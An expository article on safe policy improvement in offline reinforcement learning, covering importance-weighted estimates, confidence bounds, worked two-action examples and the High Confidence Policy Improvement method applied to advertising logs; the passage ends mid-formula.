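# Safe policy improvement from offline data: deciding whether to replace a deployed policy using only logged transitions

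## The choice between an existing policy and one learned from logs

Safe policy improvement is the problem of replacing a policy with a better one using only records of past decisions, while keeping the chance of adopting a worse one below a level chosen in advance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. A policy may determine which advertisement a visitor sees, what dose a patient receives or where a resettlement agency places a refugee. The problem belongs to offline reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed data set, without trying actions itself.

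An organisation has a policy in use (the incumbent), a log of past decisions and their results, and a new policy trained on that log (the candidate). It can switch to the candidate, keep the incumbent, or change the incumbent only in some situations. A trial run would help it decide, but a trial means using the candidate on a small scale, which in many settings is too dangerous, slow or expensive.

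Safe policy improvement limits wrong switches, which can do harm for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of software on many separate devices that can't be patched quickly, and of crop management and clinical tests, where a treatment's outcome may take years to appear. A bad update there can lose users' trust or do irreversible damage. Safe policy improvement does not limit the opposite error, wrongly keeping the incumbent, which forfeits the improvement the candidate would have brought. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody observes what the candidate would have achieved. It also tends to persist, because an incumbent that rarely tries an action produces logs that rarely contain it.

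### Definitions and the safety condition

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations), a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a) at each step. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps ahead counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

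The value of a policy π from state s, written V(s), is the expected sum of discounted rewards when π makes every decision from s onward. The value of the policy as a whole is its value at the starting state. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected sum when the first action is a and π decides everything after that. Two equations connect them:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

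Each transition in the log records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced these transitions. It is often the incumbent, but it may be an older policy or a mixture of several. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. It is useful even when no policy has been learned from the log. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of doctors who want to evaluate a treatment plan they drew up by hand.

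Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the safety condition in its general form:

Pr( V(new policy) ≥ V(incumbent) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ (zeta) is the loss relative to the incumbent that the organisation will tolerate, and δ (delta) is the accepted probability of adopting a policy that loses more than that. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, sets the stricter ζ = 0 and adds that the guarantee should not depend on how anyone tunes the algorithm. In her version the probability is over the logs that the same process could have produced, each of which may lead to a different candidate. With δ = 0.05, at most one log in twenty may lead to a policy worse than the incumbent. Laroche and colleagues use a Bayesian version, in which the log is fixed and the probability is over the environments that could have produced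 it.

When ζ is above zero, the condition allows the new policy to be slightly worse than the incumbent. A procedure that ignores the log and always returns the incumbent also satisfies the condition, so a useful method must also find improvements reasonably often. The condition covers only average reward. Galesloot and colleagues point out that guaranteeing improvement over an incumbent does not limit how often the new policy enters a dangerous state, and they add a separate constraint to limit this.

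### The importance-weighted estimate

Suppose each record is a single decision: a situation s, an action a, a reward r. The candidate's value is the average reward when situations arrive as usual and the candidate π picks the actions. The log comes from the behaviour policy μ, which picked them with other probabilities. Multiplying and dividing by μ(a | s) leaves the candidate's value unchanged and turns it into an average over actions that μ chose:

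V(π) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ μ(a | s) · [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] · r(s, a)

where d(s) is the frequency of situation s and r(s, a) the mean reward. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. To estimate the candidate's value, an analyst multiplies each logged reward by its weight and averages over the log. Actions that the candidate favours more than the behaviour policy did count for more, and actions the candidate would never take count for nothing.

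The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over possible logs, under three conditions. The analyst must know the behaviour policy's action probabilities. The behaviour policy must have given a nonzero probability to every action the candidate might take. And the candidate must not depend on the records used to evaluate it.

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate if its variance is high. Yin and colleagues split the variance into two parts, both divided by the number of records. One comes from noise in the rewards, multiplied by the squared weights. The other comes from chance in which situations and actions were recorded. Large weights increase both parts, and weights are large where the behaviour policy seldom did what the candidate would do. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for the "doubly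 robust" estimate, a popular refinement that combines the weights with a predictive model of rewards. The variance of this estimate grows in proportion to one over the probability that the behaviour policy takes the action the candidate prescribes.

### A worked example with two actions

Suppose a deployed policy randomly picks action A 95% of the time and action B 5% of the time. In a log of 1,000 one-step records, A succeeded at a rate of 0.50 and B at 0.56. The organisation must decide whether to replace the deployed policy with a candidate that always picks B.

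*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) estimates the gain over the incumbent by averaging the outcome times (W − 1) over the log, where W is the importance weight. The "− 1" subtracts the incumbent's own average outcome.

| Logged action | Records | Successes | Weight W | W − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 475 | 0 / 0.95 = 0 | −1 |
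| B | 50 | 28 | 1 / 0.05 = 20 | 19 |

Failures contribute zero, so the estimated gain is (28 × 19 − 475 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. Subtracting the incumbent's 0.503 from the candidate's 0.56 gives the same result.

The average squared contribution is (28 × 361 + 475 × 1) / 1,000 = 10.58, and subtracting the squared mean hardly changes it. The standard deviation is therefore about 3.25, and dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of about 0.103. A one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true gain with probability at most about 5%, is 0.057 − 1.645 × 0.103, or about −0.11. The log is compatible with the candidate losing 11 percentage points, so the switch is not justified with δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.

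The result is fragile because it depends on so few records. Each success with B moves the estimate by 0.019, and with 25 successes instead of 28, the estimated gain would be exactly zero.

At the same success rates, the bound reaches zero at about 8,800 records. If the true gain is 0.057, however, a log of that size gives only about a 50% chance of passing the test. An 80% chance requires roughly 20,000 records.

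More than half of the variance in the candidate's estimated value comes from luck in how often the incumbent picked B, and the analyst can remove it here by comparing the two average success rates directly. The standard error then falls to about 0.068, and the number of records required falls to about 3,900. With only 1,000 records, the lower bound is still about −0.06, so the data still don't justify a switch. For some problems, no method can justify a switch if the log is below a certain size.

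### Why long episodes make the problem much worse

Most of the interesting applications involve sequences of decisions. The probability of a whole episode under a policy is the probability of the starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each transition. The starting state and the transitions have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains is a product over the H steps of the episode:

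W = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / μ(a_H | s_H)]

The estimate is again an average, now of W times the episode's total reward. Calculating it conveniently doesn't require the transition probabilities, but the multiplication is a drawback.

Suppose each episode has three decisions between the same two actions and a total reward between 0 and 1. The candidate always picks B, so only episodes with B at all three decisions count toward its estimated value, and the incumbent produces one of these per 8,000 episodes on average. A log of 1,000 episodes has an 88% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate is exactly zero regardless of the candidate's true value. If one does occur, it has a weight of 8,000. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, it adds 8 times its reward to an estimate that should lie between 0 and 1.

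Policies that differ only mildly have the same problem over longer horizons. Suppose the behaviour policy picks between two actions with equal probability and the candidate picks them 60% and 40% of the time. The average squared weight for one step is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. Over 100 steps it is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the mean squared error can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ. It also shows that dividing by the sum of the weights, a common remedy that accepts some bias to reduce variance, can still require on the order of 2ᴴ episodes.

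Brunskill's lecture gives an example from mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The candidate's true performance was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95% lower bound computed from 100,000 logged episodes was below minus five million. The bound came from Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts b√(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the average, where n is the number of episodes and b is the largest possible weighted reward. The inequality holds for any sample size and does not assume a normal distribution, but b grows with the product of the weights. Even in the one-step example, b is 20 and the lower bound on the candidate's success rate is 0.56 − 0.77 = −0.21, which is uninformative because a success rate cannot be negative.

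One partial remedy is to weight the reward at step t by the product up to step t only, since that reward cannot depend on later actions. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this does not always reduce the variance. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the product with a single ratio, how often the candidate would visit a state divided by how often the behaviour policy visited it. Yin and colleagues report that, with a small finite set of states, estimators of this family can reduce the squared error from exponential in H to proportional to H². However, the analyst must estimate the visiting frequencies, and if the recorded states leave out something that matters, the estimate will have a bias that more data will not remove.

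### How a worse policy gets adopted

Thin coverage is the most basic cause. Coverage is the extent to which the log contains the situations and actions the candidate would produce. The strictest requirement Yin and colleagues list is that the behaviour policy give positive probability to every action in every reachable state. The most lenient they list for learning is that the log cover the states and actions of one optimal policy. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys the results and concludes that consistent improvement is impossible without coverage of the target policy, unless one makes further assumptions. He advises estimating coverage first and not deploying when it is poor. It is less clear how to measure coverage when states have continuous features. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy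 Evaluation*, describe the right notion as unsettled even for linear models and propose their own.

The errors from thin coverage are more harmful than random errors would be, because the learning procedure selects the highest estimate, and the most inflated estimates are mostly those with little data behind them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which selecting the highest estimate fails even with unlimited, evenly spread data. A treatment has a strength between 0 and 1, and the outcome rises in a straight line until strength 0.99, say, then drops to zero at strength 1. An analyst fits a straight line to the data, with a mean squared error of only about 0.003 when the best possible outcome is 1. The line's highest point is at strength 1, where it predicts 0.995 but the true outcome is zero.

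With several steps, estimation errors spread because an action-value depends on the estimated values of the states that follow. One inflated estimate for a rarely tried action raises the estimates for every state that leads to it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes this propagation as the reason offline methods usually keep the policy close to actions that the data support.

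Choosing among many candidates is a separate cause of overestimation, and it operates even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is on average worse than its estimate. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three options and 1.54 with ten. A team that trains 20 equally good candidates, each with a standard error of 0.05, should expect the winner to look about 0.09 better than it is, which is more than the estimated gain in the two-action example.

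*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero. The bias shrinks when the estimates have errors in common, as they often will if all the candidates come from one log, and when the options differ in true value.

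Evaluating the winner on fresh records removes this bias if the estimate is unbiased. Fresh records are not enough when analysts use a predictive model to fill in what would have happened, as many do. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that learned a policy from data and reported an improvement. All but two used a predictive model for the evaluation, and 35 used the same model for both choosing and evaluating the policy.

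To see how much this could matter, they simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations. Each person's chance of employment was half a personal term and half a location term, with no interaction between them, so no reassignment within the locations' capacities could raise expected employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated past cases and then placed 1,000 new arrivals. Using the same type of model and evaluation as an influential earlier study, they estimated a gain of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee data run from 22% to 75%.

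This simulation shows that a large, stable, well-calibrated estimate of improvement can appear when there is no improvement. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the real policies fail. The earlier study's team has also since produced estimates that do not rely on a model in this way. Importance weighting was unbiased in the same simulation, but with 43 locations it was too noisy to be conclusive. I think people too often have enough data to build a convincing model but too little to check it.

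The remaining cause is a log that misrepresents the conditions in which the candidate will operate. Return to the two-action example and suppose that a clerk, rather than a random number generator, chose between A and B. Half the cases are easy and half are hard, and the clerk can tell which is which, but the log doesn't record it. A succeeds in 70% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, while B does worse in both, at 65% and 25%. The clerk offers B in 7.75% of the easy cases and 2.25% of the hard ones, which is 5% overall. The log will show a success rate of 0.56 for B and 0.49 for A. A million records would put the lower bound well above zero, yet switching from A to B would lower the success rate by five percentage points in both easy and hard cases.

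Importance weighting is valid only with the correct action probabilities, and here those depend on something the log does not record. This problem is common in practice. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management as fields where people supervise the data collection and nobody knows the existing policy's probabilities. An analyst can estimate them from the log, but this works only if no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

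Information missing from the logs does less harm when it did not influence which actions were taken. Guo and colleagues note that importance weighting does not need the recorded states to be complete, whereas methods that model the environment generally do. Neither kind of method protects against change, so a bound computed from last year's customers may not hold for this year's.

### Testing a candidate or constraining the learner

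There are two broad ways to meet the safety condition. One is to test a finished candidate. The analyst computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value or its gain over the incumbent, preferably from held-out records, and approves the switch only if the bound clears the threshold. The test does not depend on how the candidate was made, so it works for both a neural network and a page of rules written by a physician. With importance weights, it also needs no model of the environment. Its weakness is the variance of the estimate, especially in long episodes. If the candidate fails, the organisation retains the incumbent and does not learn which part of the candidate was worth keeping.

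The other way is to limit, during learning, how far the candidate may depart from the incumbent. Laroche and colleagues have the learner copy the incumbent's probabilities for any action with too few records in that state, and optimise only the rest. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) mixes the new policy with the incumbent according to the size of the error at each state. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) changes the policy only where the data support a confident improvement, so the list of changes is short enough for a clinician to review. These methods make the partial switch possible, but they need the incumbent's probabilities, or a good estimate of them, and their guarantees usually rest on a model of the environment estimated from the log.

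Work with neural networks mostly uses looser constraints. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conservatism the field's main design principle and lists its forms: imitation of the logged actions, limits on the policy, pessimistic value estimates and penalties for uncertainty. Such a penalty may well make a bad policy less likely, but it does not by itself provide a δ.

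In the two-action example, suppose a constraint limits the candidate to raising B from 5% to 25% instead of 100%. The weight on B falls from 20 to 5. The estimated gain is 0.012, its standard error is 0.022 and the lower bound is about −0.024. The gain and the standard error have shrunk by the same factor, so the evidence that B is better is no stronger than before, but the possible loss is much smaller. An organisation that tolerates ζ = 0.03 can make this change but not the full switch. Its next 1,000 records will then contain about 250 trials of B instead of 50.

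When there are many kinds of cases, restricting the policy can improve the evidence as well. Bastani and colleagues (2025) choose a candidate by weighing its expected gain against the chance that a later test will confirm that gain. The policy most likely to pass stays close to the behaviour policy. It changes the action probabilities most where the actions differ most in average outcome and the outcomes vary little, and it keeps them nearly the same where the outcomes are noisy. The analyst still runs the test afterwards, on outcomes that the learning procedure did not use.

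## Testing a new advertising policy on held-out logs

Websites that choose advertisements for their visitors are a natural place to test a finished candidate policy because the logs are large, a program makes every choice and can record the probability it gave each one, and a bad policy loses money for as long as it runs. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a general method and applies it to this case. The work was done partly at Adobe, whose software selects advertisements for many large companies. The method returns either one new policy or the message "no solution found", in which case the company keeps its current policy.

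The user chooses δ and a threshold, ρ₋, that the new policy's value must reach. In the notation of the safety condition, ρ₋ is the incumbent's value minus ζ. The experiments set ρ₋ to an estimate of the incumbent's value, so ζ was zero. The method rescales each episode's total reward to between 0 and 1.

### The procedure

1. Put one fifth of the logged episodes in a search set and four fifths in a test set.
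2. Search for a single candidate using the search set only. For each policy it considers, the program predicts the lower confidence bound that the test set would give. If the prediction reaches ρ₋, the policy's score is its estimated value. If not, its score is the predicted bound. The highest score wins.
3. Compute the winner's lower confidence bound, at confidence 1 − δ, on the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋, and "no solution found" otherwise.

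The prediction in step 2 uses the average and spread from the search set and the number of episodes in the test set. This steers the search away from policies that look excellent but would fail the test because their importance weights vary too much. The guarantee holds for any search that has no access to the test episodes.

The method tests only one candidate because testing a second would weaken the guarantee. Suppose the search produced two policies, both below the threshold, and the company tested both on the same records and adopted whichever passed. Each could pass by luck with probability up to δ, so the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 2δ, or 10% when δ = 0.05. With twenty bad candidates and independent tests, the chance could reach 64%. The company could test each of the twenty at δ/20, which takes about 1.8 times as many test records for the first of the bounds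 below. But that correction requires a list of candidates fixed before anyone looks at the test records, and a search chooses later candidates based on earlier results.

Thomas (2015) stresses in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that a safe method makes adopting a bad policy unlikely in any one test, but doesn't make each policy it returns good with probability 1 − δ. Suppose a team sets δ to 0.05 and tests 100 candidates, each on fresh logs, and 90 of them are worse than the incumbent. If 5% of the worse candidates and half of the better ones pass, the team adopts 4.5 bad policies and 5 good ones on average, so nearly half of its switches are mistakes. Thomas dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" in the dissertation because it wrongly implied that improvement was guaranteed.

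An older method, conservative policy iteration, is guaranteed with high probability to change the deployed policy for the better, as long as that policy is far enough from optimal. But it needs a lot of data. On a small test problem, Thomas and colleagues found that it needed more episodes to make one change than their own method needed for the whole experiment.

### Three lower bounds

The test in step 3 can use any of three lower bounds. All of them start from the importance-weighted returns X₁, …, Xₙ, one per test episode (W times its total reward). The first bound clips these returns at a chosen level c, so that Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c), and then computes

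L = Ȳ − s √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ is the average of the clipped returns and s their standard deviation. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived it in two steps. Clipping can only lower an average, so a number below the true clipped average is also below the candidate's value. And because the clipped returns lie between 0 and c, an existing inequality (the "empirical Bernstein" inequality of Maurer and Pontil) applies to them, with c in place of the largest weighted return that could possibly occur.

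This matters most for long episodes. The bound of minus five million in Brunskill's mountain-car example comes from this evaluation paper. The largest possible weighted return in that example was more than a billion, while the largest among 100,000 episodes was about 316. The empirical Bernstein inequality without clipping gave a bound of −129,703. Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest observed return, gave 0.055. Clipping at roughly 100 raised the bound to 0.154, not far below the average weighted return of 0.191.

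A low c removes much of the candidate's estimated value, and a high c inflates the last term. The analyst must also choose c without looking at the records used to compute the bound. The program therefore chooses c using one twentieth of the test records and computes the bound on the rest.

The clipped bound requires no assumptions beyond those of importance weighting, and it remains valid even when there is a gap in coverage. If the candidate would take an action that the behaviour policy never took, the missing outcomes count as zero, so the estimate understates the candidate's value.

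The second bound is a one-sided Student's t-test, which subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the unclipped average. It also assumes that this average is normally distributed, which is false for any finite log but becomes more accurate as the log grows. With importance weights, the bound usually errs on the cautious side, because a log with few of the rare, very large weights makes both the average and the bound too low.

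The third is a version of the bootstrap called BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated"). The program draws 2,000 new samples from the test records with replacement, averages each one, and takes the bound from the low end of these averages after correcting for bias and skew. This adds the assumption that the observed records represent the true distribution well, including its upper tail. Thomas and colleagues call the method "semi-safe" when it uses either of these approximate bounds.

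The earlier two-action example shows how much the choice matters. The candidate's estimated value was 0.56 and the incumbent's was 0.503. Here c is 20, the largest possible weight, and δ is 0.05.

| Bound | 1,000 test records | 10,000 test records | Records needed to reach 0.503 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −0.21 | 0.32 | about 184,000 |
| Clipped | 0.10 | 0.45 | about 30,000 |
| Student's t | 0.39 | 0.51 | about 9,100 |

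The bootstrap gives a result close to the t-test's here. With the same 10,000 test records and the same δ, a company would switch to B if it used the t-test but not if it used the clipped bound. The t-test relies on an approximation, which is probably a good one for a single decision with a largest weight of 20.

It is less clear how far to trust the approximate bounds when the weights vary widely. Thomas and colleagues tested all three bounds on samples of 20 to 2,000 from a gamma distribution, a standard skewed distribution. The clipped bound never exceeded the true mean in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was well below the permitted 5% for small samples and approached it as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes, and was slightly above 5% in a longer run in the dissertation. But this gamma distribution has a much thinner tail than the mountain-car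 returns, whose largest value was over 1,600 times their average.

The dissertation also combines the bootstrap with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's reward under the behaviour policy. With few episodes, the bound therefore partly reflects the incumbent's value rather than the candidate's. When Thomas used small logs to test candidates that were worse than the incumbent, the bound exceeded the candidate's true value far more than 5% of the time. He argues that this does little harm, because a lower bound on the incumbent's value will rarely exceed that value. His argument holds when ζ = 0, but if a company tolerates some loss and sets the threshold below the incumbent's value, the bound for a much worse candidate could exceed the threshold when the log is small.

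### Keeping the search close to the incumbent

The search set has only 80 of the 400 logged episodes, so a search over many policies will find some that fit those 80 by accident. Such a policy seems certain to pass the held-out test but then fails it. The company is no worse off than before, but it has used up its test without finding a better policy.

Thomas and colleagues reduce this overfitting by searching only among mixtures of the incumbent π₀ and a new policy π:

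μ(a | s) = α π(a | s) + (1 − α) π₀(a | s)

With α = 0.5, if the incumbent takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture can take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The program chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the search set into as many as 20 parts, finds the best mixture on all but one of them, and scores that mixture on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and for different values of α.

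Mixing also makes the test easier to pass when episodes are long. In the one-decision, two-action example, moving part of the way to the candidate shrank the gain and its standard error by the same factor. Over many decisions, the standard error shrinks much faster than the gain. Suppose the incumbent chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always chooses the first. The average squared weight of an episode is 2²⁰, or about a million. Mixing with α = 0.5 reduces it to 87, and α = 0.2 reduces it to 2.2. It may therefore be possible to confirm the improvement from moving a fifth of the way, even if no realistic log could confirm the improvement from the full change.

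### Results on three simulated problems

The first problem was a four-by-four grid in which a program has ten steps to reach the opposite corner. The second was mountain car. In the third, the program chose between two groups of advertisements for each visitor to a website, with a click as the reward. δ was 0.05 in all three.

On mountain car, Thomas and colleagues ran the method 100 times at each of four log sizes. Using the clipped bound, the method never changed the policy with 50 episodes. It did with 900, and mixing with cross-validation reduced the number needed to 400. The t-test needed fewer episodes than the clipped bound, and the bootstrap needed the fewest, in some cases only 50. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. Cross-validation was less useful with the bootstrap. In the dissertation's grid experiments, it slightly worsened the result at 700 episodes,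 apparently because it kept the policy too close to the incumbent when overfitting was no longer a problem.

The repeated version of the method, which alternates between testing and collecting new data, never wrongly approved a policy on the grid or the advertising problem. Its error rate on mountain car was below 0.6%, far under the permitted 5%. The advertising result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten runs. If the true chance of an error somewhere in a run were 25%, all ten runs would still be free of errors about 6% of the time. The 100 runs on the grid are better evidence. In later benchmarks, the method did poorly compared with learners that stay close to the deployed policy.

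Thomas and colleagues tested the new advertising policies only on simulated visitors, although they describe the task as a real-world problem. They built the simulator with data from a large company's website, ran policies in it to produce the logs, and scored each new policy with 20,000 further simulated episodes. This checks the statistics reliably, because the true value is available for comparison. It can't check the assumptions that visitors behave the same way next month as last month, that they don't influence one another, and that the program knows every action probability exactly, because all three hold in the simulation.

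The amount of data needed for the advertising task varied a lot between simulators. The evaluation paper used one built from another company's data, with up to 20 visits per person. The incumbent earned 0.0765 clicks per person and the candidate 0.086, about 12% more. The clipped bound needed two million episodes to show any improvement. In the dissertation's simulator, with 10 visits per person, the incumbent's click rate was 0.432% and the candidate's about 0.496%, and 100,000 episodes were enough for a lower bound of 0.447%. A tenth of that log came from a policy that chose at random, and Thomas had also improved the weighting, so shorter episodes may be only part of the explanation.

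### What the guarantee leaves out

The threshold is an estimate, but the test treats it as exact. If the log understates the incumbent's value, a candidate worse than the incumbent can pass more easily. This probably didn't matter in the dissertation's example. The incumbent supplied about 900,000 of the simulated visits, so if clicks are roughly independent, a 95% upper bound on its click rate is about 0.443%. That is still below the candidate's 0.447%, though using it as the threshold would remove most of the margin.

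The problem is worse when the candidate's weighted returns vary no more than the incumbent's returns and the threshold comes from a separate log of the same size. A candidate slightly worse than the incumbent would then pass a nominal 5% t-test about 12% of the time. If both estimates come from the same log, their errors tend to be positively correlated and partly cancel when the estimates are compared.

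The company can fix this by using an upper confidence bound on the incumbent's value as the threshold and dividing δ between the two bounds. Or it can test the gain directly by averaging the reward multiplied by (W − 1), as in the two-action example. Adding 1 to each term makes it nonnegative, so the clipped bound still applies.

A harder objection is that the environment may change after the log is collected. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities in the guarantee are then only approximate, and they note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. The dissertation gives two examples from outside advertising: a robot that has worn down since its data was collected, and bacteria that have become resistant to a treatment. A larger log doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse if the extra data is older.

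Some changes are harmless, though. If all click rates fall by a fifth after a holiday, the better policy is still better. A change does harm when it affects the two policies differently, and switching policies can itself cause such a change. For example, if the incumbent showed an advertisement to 5% of visitors and the candidate shows it to everyone, visitors may tire of it. The log would not show this effect, because nobody in it saw the advertisement that often.

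A successful switch can also make later changes harder to detect. Thomas points out that repeated improvement may end in a policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given situation. Its logs then contain little information about the alternatives, so if one of them becomes better, the next test has almost no data that would show it. He suggests that a mechanism to keep the policy random may be worthwhile.

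Repeated use also adds risk. Daedalus, Thomas and colleagues' repeated version, keeps a list of approved policies and runs the one with the highest estimated value. It adds a fifth of each new batch of episodes to the search set and the rest to the test set, then tests a new candidate. After each approval it empties the test set. The threshold stays at the incumbent's original value, so a later policy can be worse than the one it replaces without violating the guarantee.

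In each round, the chance of approving a policy below the threshold is at most δ. The paper states that the chance of at least one such approval over k rounds is at most 2δ, which is wrong for more than two rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects the bound to kδ, the sum of the separate risks. With δ = 0.05, the bound after five rounds is 25% rather than 10%, and after twenty rounds it reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. He leaves open whether the slightly better bound 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ holds, because the rounds share data.

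A team that retrains and tests every day at δ = 0.05 could adopt 18 bad policies a year on average, even if every test met its guarantee. Dividing δ by 365 would reduce the risk of adopting any bad policy during the year to 5%. With the clipped bound, this requires only about 2.6 times as many records per test, because the number of records grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that doesn't empty the test set. The program uses old test records to help choose the next policy, collects new search data with that policy, and uses the new data to shape a candidate, which it then tests partly on the same old records. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small compared with the conservatism of the clipped bound, and the low error rates support this. But the strict guarantee covers Daedalus2 with the clipped bound only until its first change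 of policy.

Testing again after collecting more data raises the same difficulty. In the evaluation paper's advertising example, two million episodes gave a lower bound of 0.077 on the new policy's performance, compared with the incumbent's 0.0765. The authors judged this gain too small to justify the cost of switching, so they collected three million more episodes and computed a new 95% bound of 0.0803. Two tests, each with a 5% risk of error, can have a combined risk of up to 10%. Sequential certificates, developed later, stay valid however often an analyst checks the results.

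### Choosing a champion without an A/B test

*Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applied the three bounds to logs of real visitors. It proposed using the bounds to pick a "champion" from a set of policies without an A/B test, a live trial that assigns visitors at random to different policies. The data came from one month of a bank's campaign, with seven offers and about 200,000 interactions. On each visitor's first visit, the bank had assigned them either to its own targeting policy or to one that chose offers at random. The random policy produced about 20,000 of these interactions.

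They compared two ways of learning a policy. The greedy policy showed the offer that the visitor was most likely to click immediately, while the long-term policy aimed to maximise clicks per visitor over all visits. These aims can conflict. In one illustration, a policy gets 6 clicks in 17 visits from 4 people, while another gets one click for every two visits from people who never return. The first policy gets fewer clicks per visit (0.35 against 0.5) but more clicks per person (1.5 against 0.5).

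They trained both policies on the targeting data and divided the random data into a validation set and a test set. The long-term algorithm didn't improve steadily with every training round, so they computed a lower bound on the validation set after each round and kept the policy with the highest one. They didn't use the test set for this choice, which avoids the overestimation that comes from selecting the best of many policies. Each policy scored higher than the other on the measure it was meant to maximise. *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, a fuller account by Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, adds a second bank with twelve offers and four million interactions, of which 250,000 were random.

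These results go beyond the simulated ones because the visitors and clicks were real. But the new policies never ran, so nobody learned whether the predicted gains would appear. The charts for the first bank also compare the learned policies only with the random policy, not with the bank's own targeting policy, which is the one a switch would replace. A learned policy that beats random choice might still be worse than the bank's own.

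The estimates are also imprecise. Suppose half of the random interactions went into the test set and a policy's true click rate is 5%. If the policy shows its preferred offer 90% of the time and the random policy shows it one time in seven, the weight is 6.3. The standard error of the estimated click rate is then about half a percentage point, or a tenth of the rate. That may be enough to reject a very bad policy, but it is hardly enough to rank two good ones. Theocharous and colleagues found that the approximate bounds seemed to rank the policies clearly. But comparing lower bounds doesn't test whether one policy is better than another, and separate 95% bounds for several policies don't all hold at once with 95% confidence.

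The bank still experimented on its visitors by running a random policy on about a tenth of its traffic, and those visitors presumably clicked less. In the dissertation's simulator, random choice had a click rate of 0.27%, against the incumbent's 0.43%. The advantage over an A/B test is that the bank can use one random log to screen many candidates, including ones nobody had thought of when it collected the log. The bank could reasonably use the log to discard most candidates and then test the remaining one in a small live trial.

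### Self-normalised bounds

Weighted (or self-normalised) importance sampling reduces the noise from chance variation in how often the behaviour policy took the candidate's actions. Suppose the incumbent in the two-action example had happened to pick B 60 times instead of 50, with the same success rate. The ordinary estimate of the candidate's value would rise from 0.56 to 0.67, while the self-normalised estimate would stay at 0.56. The self-normalised estimate always lies within the range of the rewards, but its bias makes an exact bound hard to prove.

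Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, proved one for single decisions. With probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ, for any x of at least 2, the candidate's value is no lower than

B (v̂ − ε) − √(x / 2n)

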